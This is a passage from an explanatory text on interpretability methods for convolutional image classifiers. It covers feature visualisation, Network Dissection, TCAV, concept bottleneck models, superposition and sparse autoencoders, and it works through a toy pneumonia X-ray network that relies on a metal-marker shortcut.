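A single picture can mislead, though. For one unit, Olah and colleagues got what looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. They then generated several pictures at once, adding a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responds to fur texture instead. Dataset images that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, and included a spoon with a furry-looking texture. However, the extra term can add unrelated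 details just to make the pictures differ. Some units also respond to several unrelated things, such as animal faces and car bodies, so no single description fits them.

### What a whole layer keeps

Feature inversion asks how much of an image a layer retains. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, recorded a layer's activations $\Phi_0$ for a photograph, discarded the photograph, and searched for an image that produces the same activations:

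$$x^*=\arg\min_x\;\frac{\|\Phi(x)-\Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2}+\lambda R(x)$$

$\Phi(x)$ stands for the layer's activations for image $x$, and $R$ includes total variation. In a network much like AlexNet, the first few layers kept nearly everything in the image. Reconstructions from all the convolutional layers still looked like the photograph, but were fuzzier in deeper layers. From the layers after them, the search recovered similar parts in different arrangements. For instance, the reconstruction of a flamingo photograph showed several flamingos, or pieces of flamingo, in different places and sizes.

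The average error for the last layer was only 8.5%, but this measures how closely the activations match, not the pixels. With weaker regularisation, Mahendran and Vedaldi matched the activations even more closely with images that barely resembled anything natural.

In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to reconstruct images. It recovered colours and rough outlines even from the first network's predicted class probabilities. A trained network can learn what photographs usually look like, so some of the detail may be a plausible guess.

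Inversion shows what information is available to the later layers, not whether they use it. If the toy network gave the marker channel a weight of 0 instead of 3, the marker would not affect the score, but inverting the two channels would still recover it.

### Brain scans with a known answer

When a network is trained on photographs, people can compare its synthetic pictures with objects they know. This is harder with medical images, so Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter (2022), in *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data*, included two tasks to which they knew the answer. They took 136,080 slices from brain scans and added artificial lesions to about half of them. The lesions were round with soft edges in one dataset and square with sharp edges in the other. For each dataset, they trained a small network with five convolutional layers to recognise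 the altered slices. A third network learned to tell women's brains from men's, using scans of 1,854 people.

| Task | Balanced accuracy | What the synthetic images showed |
|---|---|---|
| Round lesions | 99.61% | Round spots from the second layer, a honeycomb of circles in the third |
| Square lesions | 99.35% | Square spots from the second layer, repeated near-square rectangles in the third |
| Sex | 92.22% | Stripes in the first layer, blurry and ambiguous patterns later |

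The method recovered the shapes of the lesions, which is encouraging. But Eitel and colleagues knew what to look for, and a square is easier to recognise when the viewer expects it. A stricter test would be to have people who had not seen the lesions describe them from the pictures.

The sex classifier was accurate, but its higher-level pictures were hard to interpret. Eitel and colleagues suggest that it may have needed more training data. It may also rely on differences that are spread across the brain and have no characteristic shape. This suggests that activation maximisation would reveal a crisp metal marker in the pneumonia network more readily than a vague opacity.

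### How well people can predict a unit's response

If a picture explains a unit, people who have seen it should be able to predict what else activates the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using channels of Inception V1, a Google network that Olah and colleagues had studied. Participants saw reference images that activated a channel very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

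The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with photographs. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. When participants saw just one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs.

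So the synthetic images do carry information. But the task was easy, since the two new photographs came from the extremes of the channel's range. It may also have favoured natural images, because someone who sees nine dogs on lawns can pick the tenth dog on a lawn without knowing whether the channel detects dogs or grass. Olah and colleagues consider the main strength of synthetic images to be that they can separate the two.

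Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which this strength should help. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. The study recruited 323 people online, and each saw only one type of reference image.

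| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs with one clear patch, or a mixture of synthetic images and photographs | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than the alternatives. Even a crude rule, such as always choosing the copy in which the main object remains visible, reached 63%. The two lead researchers also took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants, so carelessness among the participants probably doesn't explain the results. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that squares of a fixed size are a coarse tool, which may have hidden a finer advantage of synthetic images.

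One reply is that the experiments tested an old method, that of Olah and colleagues. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) noticed that in newer, deeper networks this method produces far more fine detail than natural images contain. Their method, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves and fixes the strength of each wave at its average in real photographs. The search can then only shift the waves, which is enough to form objects.

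In a test of 174 people on much the same task, participants did significantly better with MACO's images than with those made by the older method. The older method's images gave no significant advantage over having no images. But no group saw photographs, so the study does not show that MACO's images help more than photographs do. Fel and colleagues also concede that realistic images need not explain a network well, and that exposing a spurious feature may require an unnatural image.

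### Whether the network treats synthetic images like photographs

A synthetic image might also activate the right unit through different earlier units than photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, checked this for the output units of Inception V1, whose classes are known. If a synthetic cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same earlier units as photographs of cats do. They compared the activations in every layer using rank correlation, rescaled so that 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes.

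The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the first two thirds, a synthetic cat resembled a photographed cat about as little as a photographed pizza did. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a drawing of a cat also has different textures from a photograph, but the mismatch extended to layers that supposedly detect parts of objects. The test covered only output units and one method, so it is weaker evidence about units in the middle of a network.

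Geirhos and colleagues also showed that a developer could fake these images. They added a small circuit that distinguishes photographs from images being synthesized and sends the two along different paths. The altered network still classified photographs almost as well as before (68.7% accuracy, down from 69.1%), but the developer could make the synthesized images show anything, such as the Mona Lisa. A regulator who receives a finished network from a company therefore can't rely on such images alone.

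Geirhos and colleagues' third argument is mathematical. Activation maximisation finds the maximum of a function, which reveals little about its other values. Two units could both respond most to the same picture of a marker and least to the same blank image, yet respond quite differently to a half-hidden marker. They prove that, without strong assumptions about the network, even knowing both extremes does not guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image's activation will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. The method can still be useful in practice, as the 82% in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues shows.

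The two camps disagree less about practice than about theory. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using it to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis, and always together with dataset images. They note, though, that a dishonest developer can manipulate those images too.

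For the X-ray network, an analyst might look at the X-rays that activate a channel most strongly and notice a marker in each. If the synthetic image also contains bright, letter-like shapes, the channel may be responding to the marker. To test this, the analyst can paste a marker onto X-rays that lack one and measure the activation, then repeat the test with another bright object of similar size. If only the marker raises the activation much, the channel probably detects markers rather than bright objects in general.

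## Testing whether the network represents a concept you can name

An analyst can start from a concept, such as a metal marker, and look for it in the network, rather than start from a unit and work out what it detects. The network represents the concept if its activations show whether the concept is present in the image, and it uses the concept if its score depends on that information. Representation is much easier to demonstrate than use, and people often confuse evidence of the two.

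### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared every unit in a network with a long list of concepts. They merged several datasets into one, Broden, which covers colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes. Most of its labels are masks that mark exactly which pixels belong to a concept. The procedure for one unit is:

1. Run the network on every image and record the unit's activation at every position.
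2. Find the threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the concept masks and mark every pixel above the threshold. The marked pixels are the unit's mask.
4. Calculate how far the unit's masks overlap with those of each concept.
5. Label the unit with the concept that overlaps most, and call it a detector if the overlap exceeds 0.04.

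The measure of overlap is intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x|M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the mask of unit $k$ on image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the mask of concept $c$. Suppose the unit's mask has 30 pixels, the concept's mask has 50, and they share 20. Together they cover 30 + 50 − 20 = 60 pixels, so the overlap is 20/60 = 0.33. The overlap is lower when the unit responds outside the concept or misses parts of it.

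A cut-off of 0.04 is stricter than it sounds, because the activation threshold keeps the overlap low. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels and the unit's mask covers 0.5%, the overlap can't exceed 0.1 even if the whole mask falls within the concept. The exact cut-off is still arbitrary. Bau and colleagues found that changing it altered the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

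They also asked people whether the labels described the image patches that activated each unit most. For an AlexNet trained on photographs of places, and counting only units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. For the same layers, they accepted 91% and 82% of the descriptions written by people. The method can only find concepts that are in the dataset, and Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that early layers detect. It also can't test whether a network detects metal markers in X-rays until somebody adds X-rays with the markers outlined.

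The detectors followed the usual progression from simple patterns to parts and objects. In the last convolutional layer, ResNet had detectors for the largest number of distinct concepts, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet (another name for Inception V1) and AlexNet. Networks trained to recognise places had detectors for more concepts than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because recognising a place such as a kitchen requires recognising several objects.

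In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) give exact counts for a VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. They used a segmentation model to draw the concept masks, tested 1,825 concepts and raised the share of activations above the threshold to 1%.

| Distinct concepts with a detector | Two layers before the last convolutional layer | Last convolutional layer |
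|---|---|---|
| Objects | 28 | 51 |
| Object parts | 25 | 22 |
| Materials | 9 | 12 |
| Colours | 8 | 8 |

One of the 512 units in this network's last convolutional layer had become an airplane detector, although nobody had labelled any objects in the training data. Its overlap was only 0.09, but a threshold on its activation separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet photographs with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

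### Switching units off

The overlap shows what a unit responds to, not whether the rest of the network depends on it. To find out, Bau, Zhu and colleagues forced selected units in the last convolutional layer to output 0, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell one kind of place from all the others. These are the results for ski resorts:

| Units switched off | Accuracy for "ski resort" (chance: 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance: 0.27%) |
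|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | Not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Switching off the 20 most important units for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average across classes.

This is strong evidence that each class depends on a few units, but weaker evidence that the units' labels are correct, because the researchers chose the units by their effect on accuracy. If the "snow" unit actually responded to any bright, smooth surface, switching it off would lower accuracy just as much.

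Earlier experiments seemed to show that such units hardly matter. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites a finding that removing units selective for one class harms overall accuracy no more than removing other units. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, also conclude that interpretable units are not critical to how well a network generalises. The ski resort figures suggest how both sides can be right. Without its 20 most important units, the network could barely recognise ski resorts, yet its overall accuracy fell by only 0.7 percentage points. Anyone who suspects that a pneumonia network relies on markers should therefore measure the effect on X-rays with markers, since overall accuracy may hardly change.

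### Naming units automatically

Several systems name units without a fixed list of outlined concepts. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduces MILAN, which writes free-text descriptions. The researchers showed people the image regions that most activated each of about 20,000 units, asked what the regions had in common, and trained a captioning model on the answers. For a new unit, MILAN looks for the description $d$ with the highest value of

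$$\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d)$$

$E$ is the set of regions that activate the unit most, taken from 15 images. The first term is high if a person would probably describe these regions as $d$. The second term lowers the score of descriptions that people give to all kinds of units. MILAN matched human descriptions better than Network Dissection did, but it described brass instruments as noodle dishes, and some of its descriptions were as vague as "similar color patterns".

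*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) names units without using human descriptions of them. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts that can rate how well any text fits any image. CLIP rates 20,000 common English words against every image in a collection. CLIP-Dissect then records a unit's average activation on each image and chooses the word whose ratings best match the activations, giving most weight to images that activate the unit strongly. The images need no labels, and naming all the units in five layers of a ResNet-50 took four minutes. Oikarinen and Weng considered the name a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units.

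Newer systems also check their suggestions against the network. In LINE, by Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), a language model proposes a name, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the network's average activation on the pictures is the name's rating. The language model then uses the ratings so far to propose a better name. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a more general name, LINE selects the highest-rated name. For one unit, the search started with "pool table" and "dumbbell" and ended with "weightlifting".

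LINE depends on a language model and an image generator that can handle the subject, which Zaigrajew and colleagues see as an obstacle for medical images. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses a version of CLIP specialised in skin lesion photographs for its tests on such images. Testing a pneumonia network would require a similar model for chest X-rays.

### How accurate the names are

Another way to test a unit's name is to generate pictures of the concept it names. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) runs the network on these pictures and on a set of ordinary photographs, then compares the unit's activations. Its main measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph, so a useless name scores about 0.5. As a check, Kopf and colleagues tested output units, whose true names are the class names.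 True names scored 0.98 or 0.99, and random names scored 0.44 to 0.49.

For inner units of a ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.95 and MILAN 0.44. The comparison may be slightly unfair to MILAN, because an image generator can't make much use of a description like "white areas". Names for units in lower layers generally scored lower. In tests by Zaigrajew and colleagues, LINE averaged 0.95 over six networks and CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.84.

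But a high AUC does not mean that the name is right. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, explain why with a unit that responds to pets. Suppose the unit is shown six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and responds to the dogs and the cat.

| Name | Activating pictures that the name fits | Pictures fitting the name that activate the unit | Overlap |
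|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

If a unit responds to pets, the pictures that activate it most fit both "pet" and "animal", so people who look only at those pictures can't tell which concept it represents. Testing the unit on generated pictures of a concept can't separate "pet" from "dog", because pictures of dogs all activate it too. The overlap between the unit's activations and the concept identifies "pet" because it is lower for concepts that are too broad or too narrow.

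Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by randomly removing half of a correct concept's labels or adding as many wrong ones. A sound measure's score should fall in both cases. Only five did so reliably, including ordinary correlation and the overlap measure that Network Dissection uses. Both of CoSy's measures failed to penalise names that are too narrow. So if a unit responds to several unrelated things, such as metal markers and chest drains, the name "metal marker" could pass CoSy's test easily, and an analyst who trusted it would overlook the drains.

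Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore also had another model rate how well each unit's name fits ordinary images, and correlated those ratings with the unit's activations. LINE did best overall, but its average correlation was only about 0.05, where 1 would be perfect. Errors in the ratings probably lower this figure, but the names still predict very little about how a unit responds to ordinary images, even when pictures of the named concept activate it strongly.

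Some units may be better left unnamed, since a wrong name is worse for an analyst than none. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) selects units whose strongest activations are well above their typical ones, generates pictures from each proposed name, and drops the name if the pictures fail to activate the unit. For one unit, 98% of the pictures generated from "curly dense coat" activated it, compared with 26% for "small round beards". The average success rate was about 86%, compared with 45% to 58% for earlier systems, though dropping names that fail this same test naturally raises the rate.

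### Linear probes

Not every concept has a unit of its own. In the toy network, let $a$ be the average of channel A (opacity) and $b$ the average of channel B (marker). A different network could store their sum and difference instead and produce the same score:

$$a+3b-2=2(a+b)-(a-b)-2$$

Neither the sum nor the difference stands for a single concept. Bau, Zhou and colleagues similarly mixed the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with a random rotation. The mixed channels contained the same information, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Training therefore tends to give concepts their own units, although the network could work just as well if it didn't.

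A linear probe tests for a concept across all of a layer's channels together. The analyst collects images with and without the concept, records the layer's activations for each, and trains a classifier that computes a weighted sum of those activations. If the classifier recognises the concept in new images, the layer represents it. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) found that such classifiers recognised colours well in every layer, but recognised objects better in the higher layers.

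Testing the classifier on new images is essential. A layer with seven by seven cells and 512 channels has 25,088 activations per image, so a linear classifier trained on 30 X-rays that show a marker and 30 that don't can almost always separate them perfectly, even if the labels are shuffled.

Even when a probe succeeds on new images, training may not have taught the network anything about the concept. If the marker is always in the same corner, for example, a linear classifier might find it in the raw pixels. Running the same probe on the pixels and on an untrained copy of the network shows how much training added. A failed probe doesn't prove that the concept is absent, since the layer may represent it in a way that a weighted sum can't detect.

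Most importantly, neither a successful probe nor feature inversion shows whether the network uses the information it recovers. If the toy network gave channel B a weight of 0, so that its score was $a-2$, a probe would still find the marker every time.

### TCAV

Kim and colleagues' method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), also measures how the score changes when the activations move towards the concept.

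1. Collect images that show the concept, for example striped objects, and a set of random images.
2. Record the activations of one layer for both sets.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate them. The direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing towards the concept images, is the concept direction $v_C$.
4. For each image of the class in question, such as zebras, calculate how fast the class score rises when the activations move a little in that direction.
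5. Report the share of the images for which it rises.

Step 4 is a directional derivative. If $f(x)$ stands for the layer's activations and $h$ for the class score as a function of them, then

$$S_C(x)=\nabla h(f(x))\cdot v_C,\qquad \text{TCAV}=\frac{\text{number of images with }S_C(x)>0}{\text{number of images}}$$

If we treat the pooled channels $(a,b)$ of the toy network as the layer, the network's score is $a+3b-2$ and its gradient is $(1,3)$. The marker's direction is $(0,1)$ and the opacity's is $(1,0)$, so the derivatives are 3 and 1. Both are positive for every X-ray, so both concepts get a TCAV score of 1.0, even though the network is three times as sensitive to the marker. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the size of the derivative as well as its sign, and it makes sense to report both.

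The derivative for the marker is also 3 on X-rays that have no marker. A TCAV score of 1.0, like a plain gradient, therefore shows that adding a bit of marker would raise the pneumonia score, but not that markers contributed to any actual diagnosis. Covering the marker in an X-ray can test whether it contributed to that diagnosis.

Any two sets of images yield some direction, even if the "concept" images were chosen at random. In the toy network, the derivative along a given direction is the same for every X-ray, so a meaningless direction gets a TCAV score of either 0 or 1, and 1 looks like a perfect result. Kim and colleagues guard against this by repeating the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images and using a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high TCAV score for zebras but failed this test and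 was removed.

A concept can pass this test without being important. If the scores averaged 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2, 500 runs would give a clearly significant t-value of about 3.4, even though 0.53 is barely above chance.

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them, varying the share of wrong captions between networks. They then removed the captions and measured how much accuracy fell, which showed roughly how much each network had relied on them. The TCAV scores they report for cabs and cucumbers closely matched this estimate. However, most concepts of interest in medicine are harder to tell apart than captions and objects.

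Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The score for a type of aneurysm was relatively high for the mildest grade of disease, although doctors associate that aneurysm with a higher grade. The network often rated mild cases as moderate, so TCAV may have pointed to a cause of the error. It could do so only because someone had thought of testing for aneurysms, and finding concepts that nobody has thought of requires methods that work without labels.

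### Choosing the concept images

The concept direction depends on everything that distinguishes the concept images from the random ones. Suppose again that the toy network's score is $a-2$. If the hospital uses markers mainly for very ill patients, the X-rays with markers will also show more opacity, and the classifier might learn the direction $(0.6,0.8)$. The derivative along that direction is 0.6 for every X-ray, so the marker gets a TCAV score of 1.0 even though it has no effect on the network's score.

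Repeating the procedure with other random images would not reveal the mistake, because the concept images stay the same. A better comparison would be the same X-rays with and without a marker, so that nothing else differs. Sorting other images by how well they match the direction also helps. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a direction for "CEO", pinstripes came first, which suggests that the direction largely reflected suits and ties.

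Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested how the choice of concept images affects the results, using artificial pictures whose true concepts they knew. The task was to classify single objects by shape, colour and texture. When the concept images came from the same source as the task images, the learned directions had an average similarity of 0.96 to the true ones (1 means identical). When they came from a visually different source, such as abstract striped patterns for "striped", the similarity fell to 0.47, and accuracy in recognising the concepts in the task images fell from 100% to 77%.

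### Post hoc concept bottleneck models

These measurements were part of a study of post hoc concept bottleneck models, which turn concept directions into a new classifier. The developer keeps the trained network up to a late layer, uses it to calculate a value for each listed concept, and trains a new final layer that takes only these values as input. The values for "yellow belly" and "black crown" might then explain a bird classifier's answer. Like explanations from networks retrained for class activation maps, these don't automatically apply to the original network's decisions.

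Schmalwasser and colleagues show that such models cannot be judged by accuracy alone, though developers usually judge them by whether they classify as accurately as the original. They replaced the concept directions with meaningless random ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random directions, and models with real concepts did only slightly better than models with equally many random ones.

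In the toy network, for example, a developer could call the sum $a+b$ "stripes" and the difference $a-b$ "wheel". A new final layer can learn the weights 2 and −1 and reproduce the original score exactly, as in the equation above. The explanation for a pneumonia diagnosis would then be the presence of stripes and the absence of a wheel. Random combinations of many channels also preserve most of the information in those channels, and the final layer can learn to undo the mixing.

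On the artificial pictures, the new final layer reached 100% accuracy even with concept images from the visually different source. To test whether each value measured the concept it was named after, Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the learned final layer with the correct rule for deriving the class from the concepts. Accuracy fell to 21% with the visually different concept images but stayed at 100% with concept images from the same source as the task images.

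Many developers have a vision-language model label the concepts instead. Random errors in these labels largely cancel out, unlike systematic errors such as labelling every stretch of water "boat". With 25% of the labels wrong at random, the model still recognised 98% of the concepts correctly. When the labels came from Grounding DINO, a system that finds objects from text descriptions, the learned final layer again reached 100% accuracy, but the correct rule reached only 4%, where guessing would give about 3%. Grounding DINO may do better on photographs, because it learned from natural images and these were geometric shapes on a white background.

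Analysts working with real images rarely have the true concepts to compare with, but Schmalwasser and colleagues offer a check that needs no concept labels for the task images. The analyst trains a classifier to tell the concept images from the task images by their activations. The more easily the classifier separates them, the less likely the concept directions are to transfer. In their experiments, this measure correlated with the actual errors at more than 0.9. An analyst who wants to test one hospital's pneumonia network with X-rays from another hospital can run this check first.

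## Discovering features that nobody named in advance

An analyst could look for features that nobody has thought of testing for by describing each unit in turn, but many units respond to several unrelated things. Most newer methods therefore use the network's activations to find directions (combinations of channels). These methods turn up features that people had missed, but they don't produce a definitive list, because the results depend on the method, its settings and sometimes the random numbers it starts from.

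### Why one unit responds to unrelated things

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Synthetic images generated to activate this unit show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it does not seem to detect a subtle property that cats and cars share. Researchers call such units polysemantic.

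Olah and colleagues also saw how such a mixture can arise. One layer of the network has a unit that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads this car feature across several units that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping it in a separate unit. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two don't appear together.

The proposed explanation is superposition, which means that a layer represents more features than it has channels by giving them overlapping directions. For example, suppose that two channels have to represent lung opacity, a metal marker and a chest drain. (In this example, activations can be negative.) The three directions can lie 120 degrees apart:

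$$w_1=(1,\,0),\qquad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The overlap of two directions is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Here it is −0.5 for every pair. If the features have strengths $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, the activations are $h=f_1w_1+f_2w_2+f_3w_3$. A later layer can read a feature back by calculating the overlap of $h$ with that feature's direction and applying a ReLU.

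If the image contains only a marker of strength 4, the three overlaps are −2, 4 and −2. The ReLU turns them into 0, 4 and 0, which are the correct strengths. If the image also contains opacity of strength 1, the overlap for opacity is 1 − 2 = −1, so the ReLU sets it to zero, and the marker comes out as 3.5. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that if all three features are equally strong, the activations cancel to zero, and no method can tell the image from an empty one.

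Superposition works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most images. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The networks also tended to represent features that occur together as directions at right angles to each other, so that they don't interfere. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over from these networks to real ones.

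A unit that responds to several features does not prove superposition. The network in the earlier example, which stores the sum and the difference of opacity and marker, also has such units, even though its two channels have room for both features.

Superposition is one reason a linear probe can fail on a feature that the network represents. Shi and colleagues consider a single number that one feature raises and another lowers. If each feature is present in 1% of images, a readout with a ReLU recovers about 99% of the variation in each, but the best linear readout recovers only half.

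### Clustering pieces of images

One of the first methods to find concepts automatically was ACE, short for automated concept-based explanation, from Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. It works on one class at a time:

1. Take some images of the class (50 were enough for ImageNet classes) and divide each of them three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments.
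2. Enlarge every segment to the network's usual input size, run it through the network and record the activations in a late layer.
3. Sort the segments into groups with similar activations, using k-means clustering, and discard segments that are far from the centre of their group.
4. Rank the groups by their TCAV scores.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to the network Inception-V3 and 100 ImageNet classes. Thirty participants, asked to find the odd one out among six pictures, were right 99% of the time for ACE's groups and 97% for concepts that people had labelled. Removing the five top-ranked concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the test images it had got right.

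For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues then inspected 50 training images and found a jersey in 48. An analyst using TCAV alone might well have tested only for the ball.

Discarding unusual segments keeps the groups consistent, but it also removes rare features. In an example from Ghorbani and colleagues, grass appears in only one picture of a police van, and discarding it does no harm. But a chest drain visible in one of 50 X-rays would also be discarded, even if the network's classification of that X-ray depended on it.

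In *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026) object that ACE divides the image without regard to the network, so it explains image regions rather than the network's own concepts. An enlarged segment is also unlike anything in the training data. They instead run whole images through a ResNet34 and use k-means to cluster the activations at individual positions, separately for each class. They then assign each position in a new image to the nearest cluster, which groups positions that the network represents similarly into regions. The predicted class is the one whose clusters cover the most positions.

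These predictions allow a check on the clusters, because they should be about as accurate as the network's own:

| Source of the prediction | Ten object classes (STL10) | 200 bird species (CUB-200) |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 86.1% | 79.1% |
| Clusters from the last block of layers | 85.5% | 75.2% |
| Clusters from the last three blocks | 77.9% | 52.8% |

Using more blocks gives more detailed maps, but the resulting predictions must differ from the network's for at least a quarter of the bird test images. The clusters can hardly explain the network's decisions on those images.

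### Splitting activations into concepts that add up

K-means puts every piece of an image into a single group, although one patch of an X-ray can show both opacity and a marker. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023) allow for mixtures in *CRAFT*. Their method cuts images of one class into patches and records the activations in a matrix $A$, with one row per patch and one column per channel. It then looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries:

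$$A\approx UW^\top,\qquad U\ge0,\; W\ge0$$

Each row of $W^\top$ is a concept direction, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in one patch. Because nothing is negative, concepts can only add to each other and never cancel. Here is an example with three patches and two channels:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&2\\6&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\2&0\\2&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

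Concept 1 raises both channels equally, and concept 2 raises only the first channel. Patch 1 contains only concept 2, patch 2 contains only concept 1, and patch 3 contains both. If patch 1 shows a marker, patch 2 shows opacity and patch 3 shows both, the analyst can guess that concept 1 is opacity and concept 2 is the marker. If a concept still looks like a mixture, CRAFT can repeat the factorisation in an earlier layer.

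According to *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023), CRAFT ranks concepts by Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output comes from each concept. In the toy network, where the score is $a+3b-2$, TCAV gave both opacity and marker 1.0. If both varied independently and equally widely, their Sobol indices would be 0.1 and 0.9, because the variation grows with the square of the weight. These indices are much closer to what a doctor would want to know than the equal TCAV scores.

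In *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks*, Saini and Papalexakis (2020) factorised images, units and pixels together without any labels. In a ResNet-18, the groups of units belonging to different concepts overlapped less in deeper layers.

These factorisations leave the naming to people, who may not find one name that fits. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, show a concept that highlights different parts of a guitar in different pictures. Their alternative, language-anchored decomposition, starts with the names. A language model proposes 25 short descriptions for a class, such as "pointy ears" for cats. CLIP then rates how well each description fits each position in the image, with a small red circle drawn around the position. The method uses these ratings as a fixed matrix $S$ in place of $U$ and searches only for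 the directions:

$$\min_{W\ge0}\;\tfrac12\,\|A-SW^\top\|^2$$

In this version, $A$ has one row per image position. The classifier itself stays unchanged.

Akash and colleagues measured how far the network's performance fell when they removed the top concepts; a larger fall meant a higher score. On ImageNet, their method scored 0.902, above CRAFT at 0.808 but below FACE, a factorisation also designed to reproduce the network's predictions, at 0.939. When they had the computer learn the amounts instead of taking them from CLIP, the score dropped to 0.507. On photographs of the retina, their method scored highest, at 0.954, ahead of FACE at 0.863.

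So the names seem to steer the search towards directions that matter to the classifier. It is less clear that the names are right, since the test would give the same result if someone swapped two of them. The method also loses some of the advantage of unsupervised discovery, because it can only return descriptions the language model proposed. For example, a language model asked for visible signs of pneumonia would probably not suggest a metal marker.

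### Sparse autoencoders

Clustering and factorisation usually summarise a layer with a few dozen concepts per class. If superposition is common, a layer may hold more features than channels, and finding them takes a longer list of directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns such a list. Its input $h$ consists of the activations of all channels at one position, and it calculates

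$$z=\text{ReLU}(Eh+b),\qquad \hat h=Dz+c$$

The entries of $z$ are the feature strengths, and there are usually several times as many as there are channels. The columns of $D$ are the feature directions, each of length 1, and $\hat h$ is the reconstruction of $h$. Training adjusts $E$, $D$, $b$ and $c$ to minimise

$$L=\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

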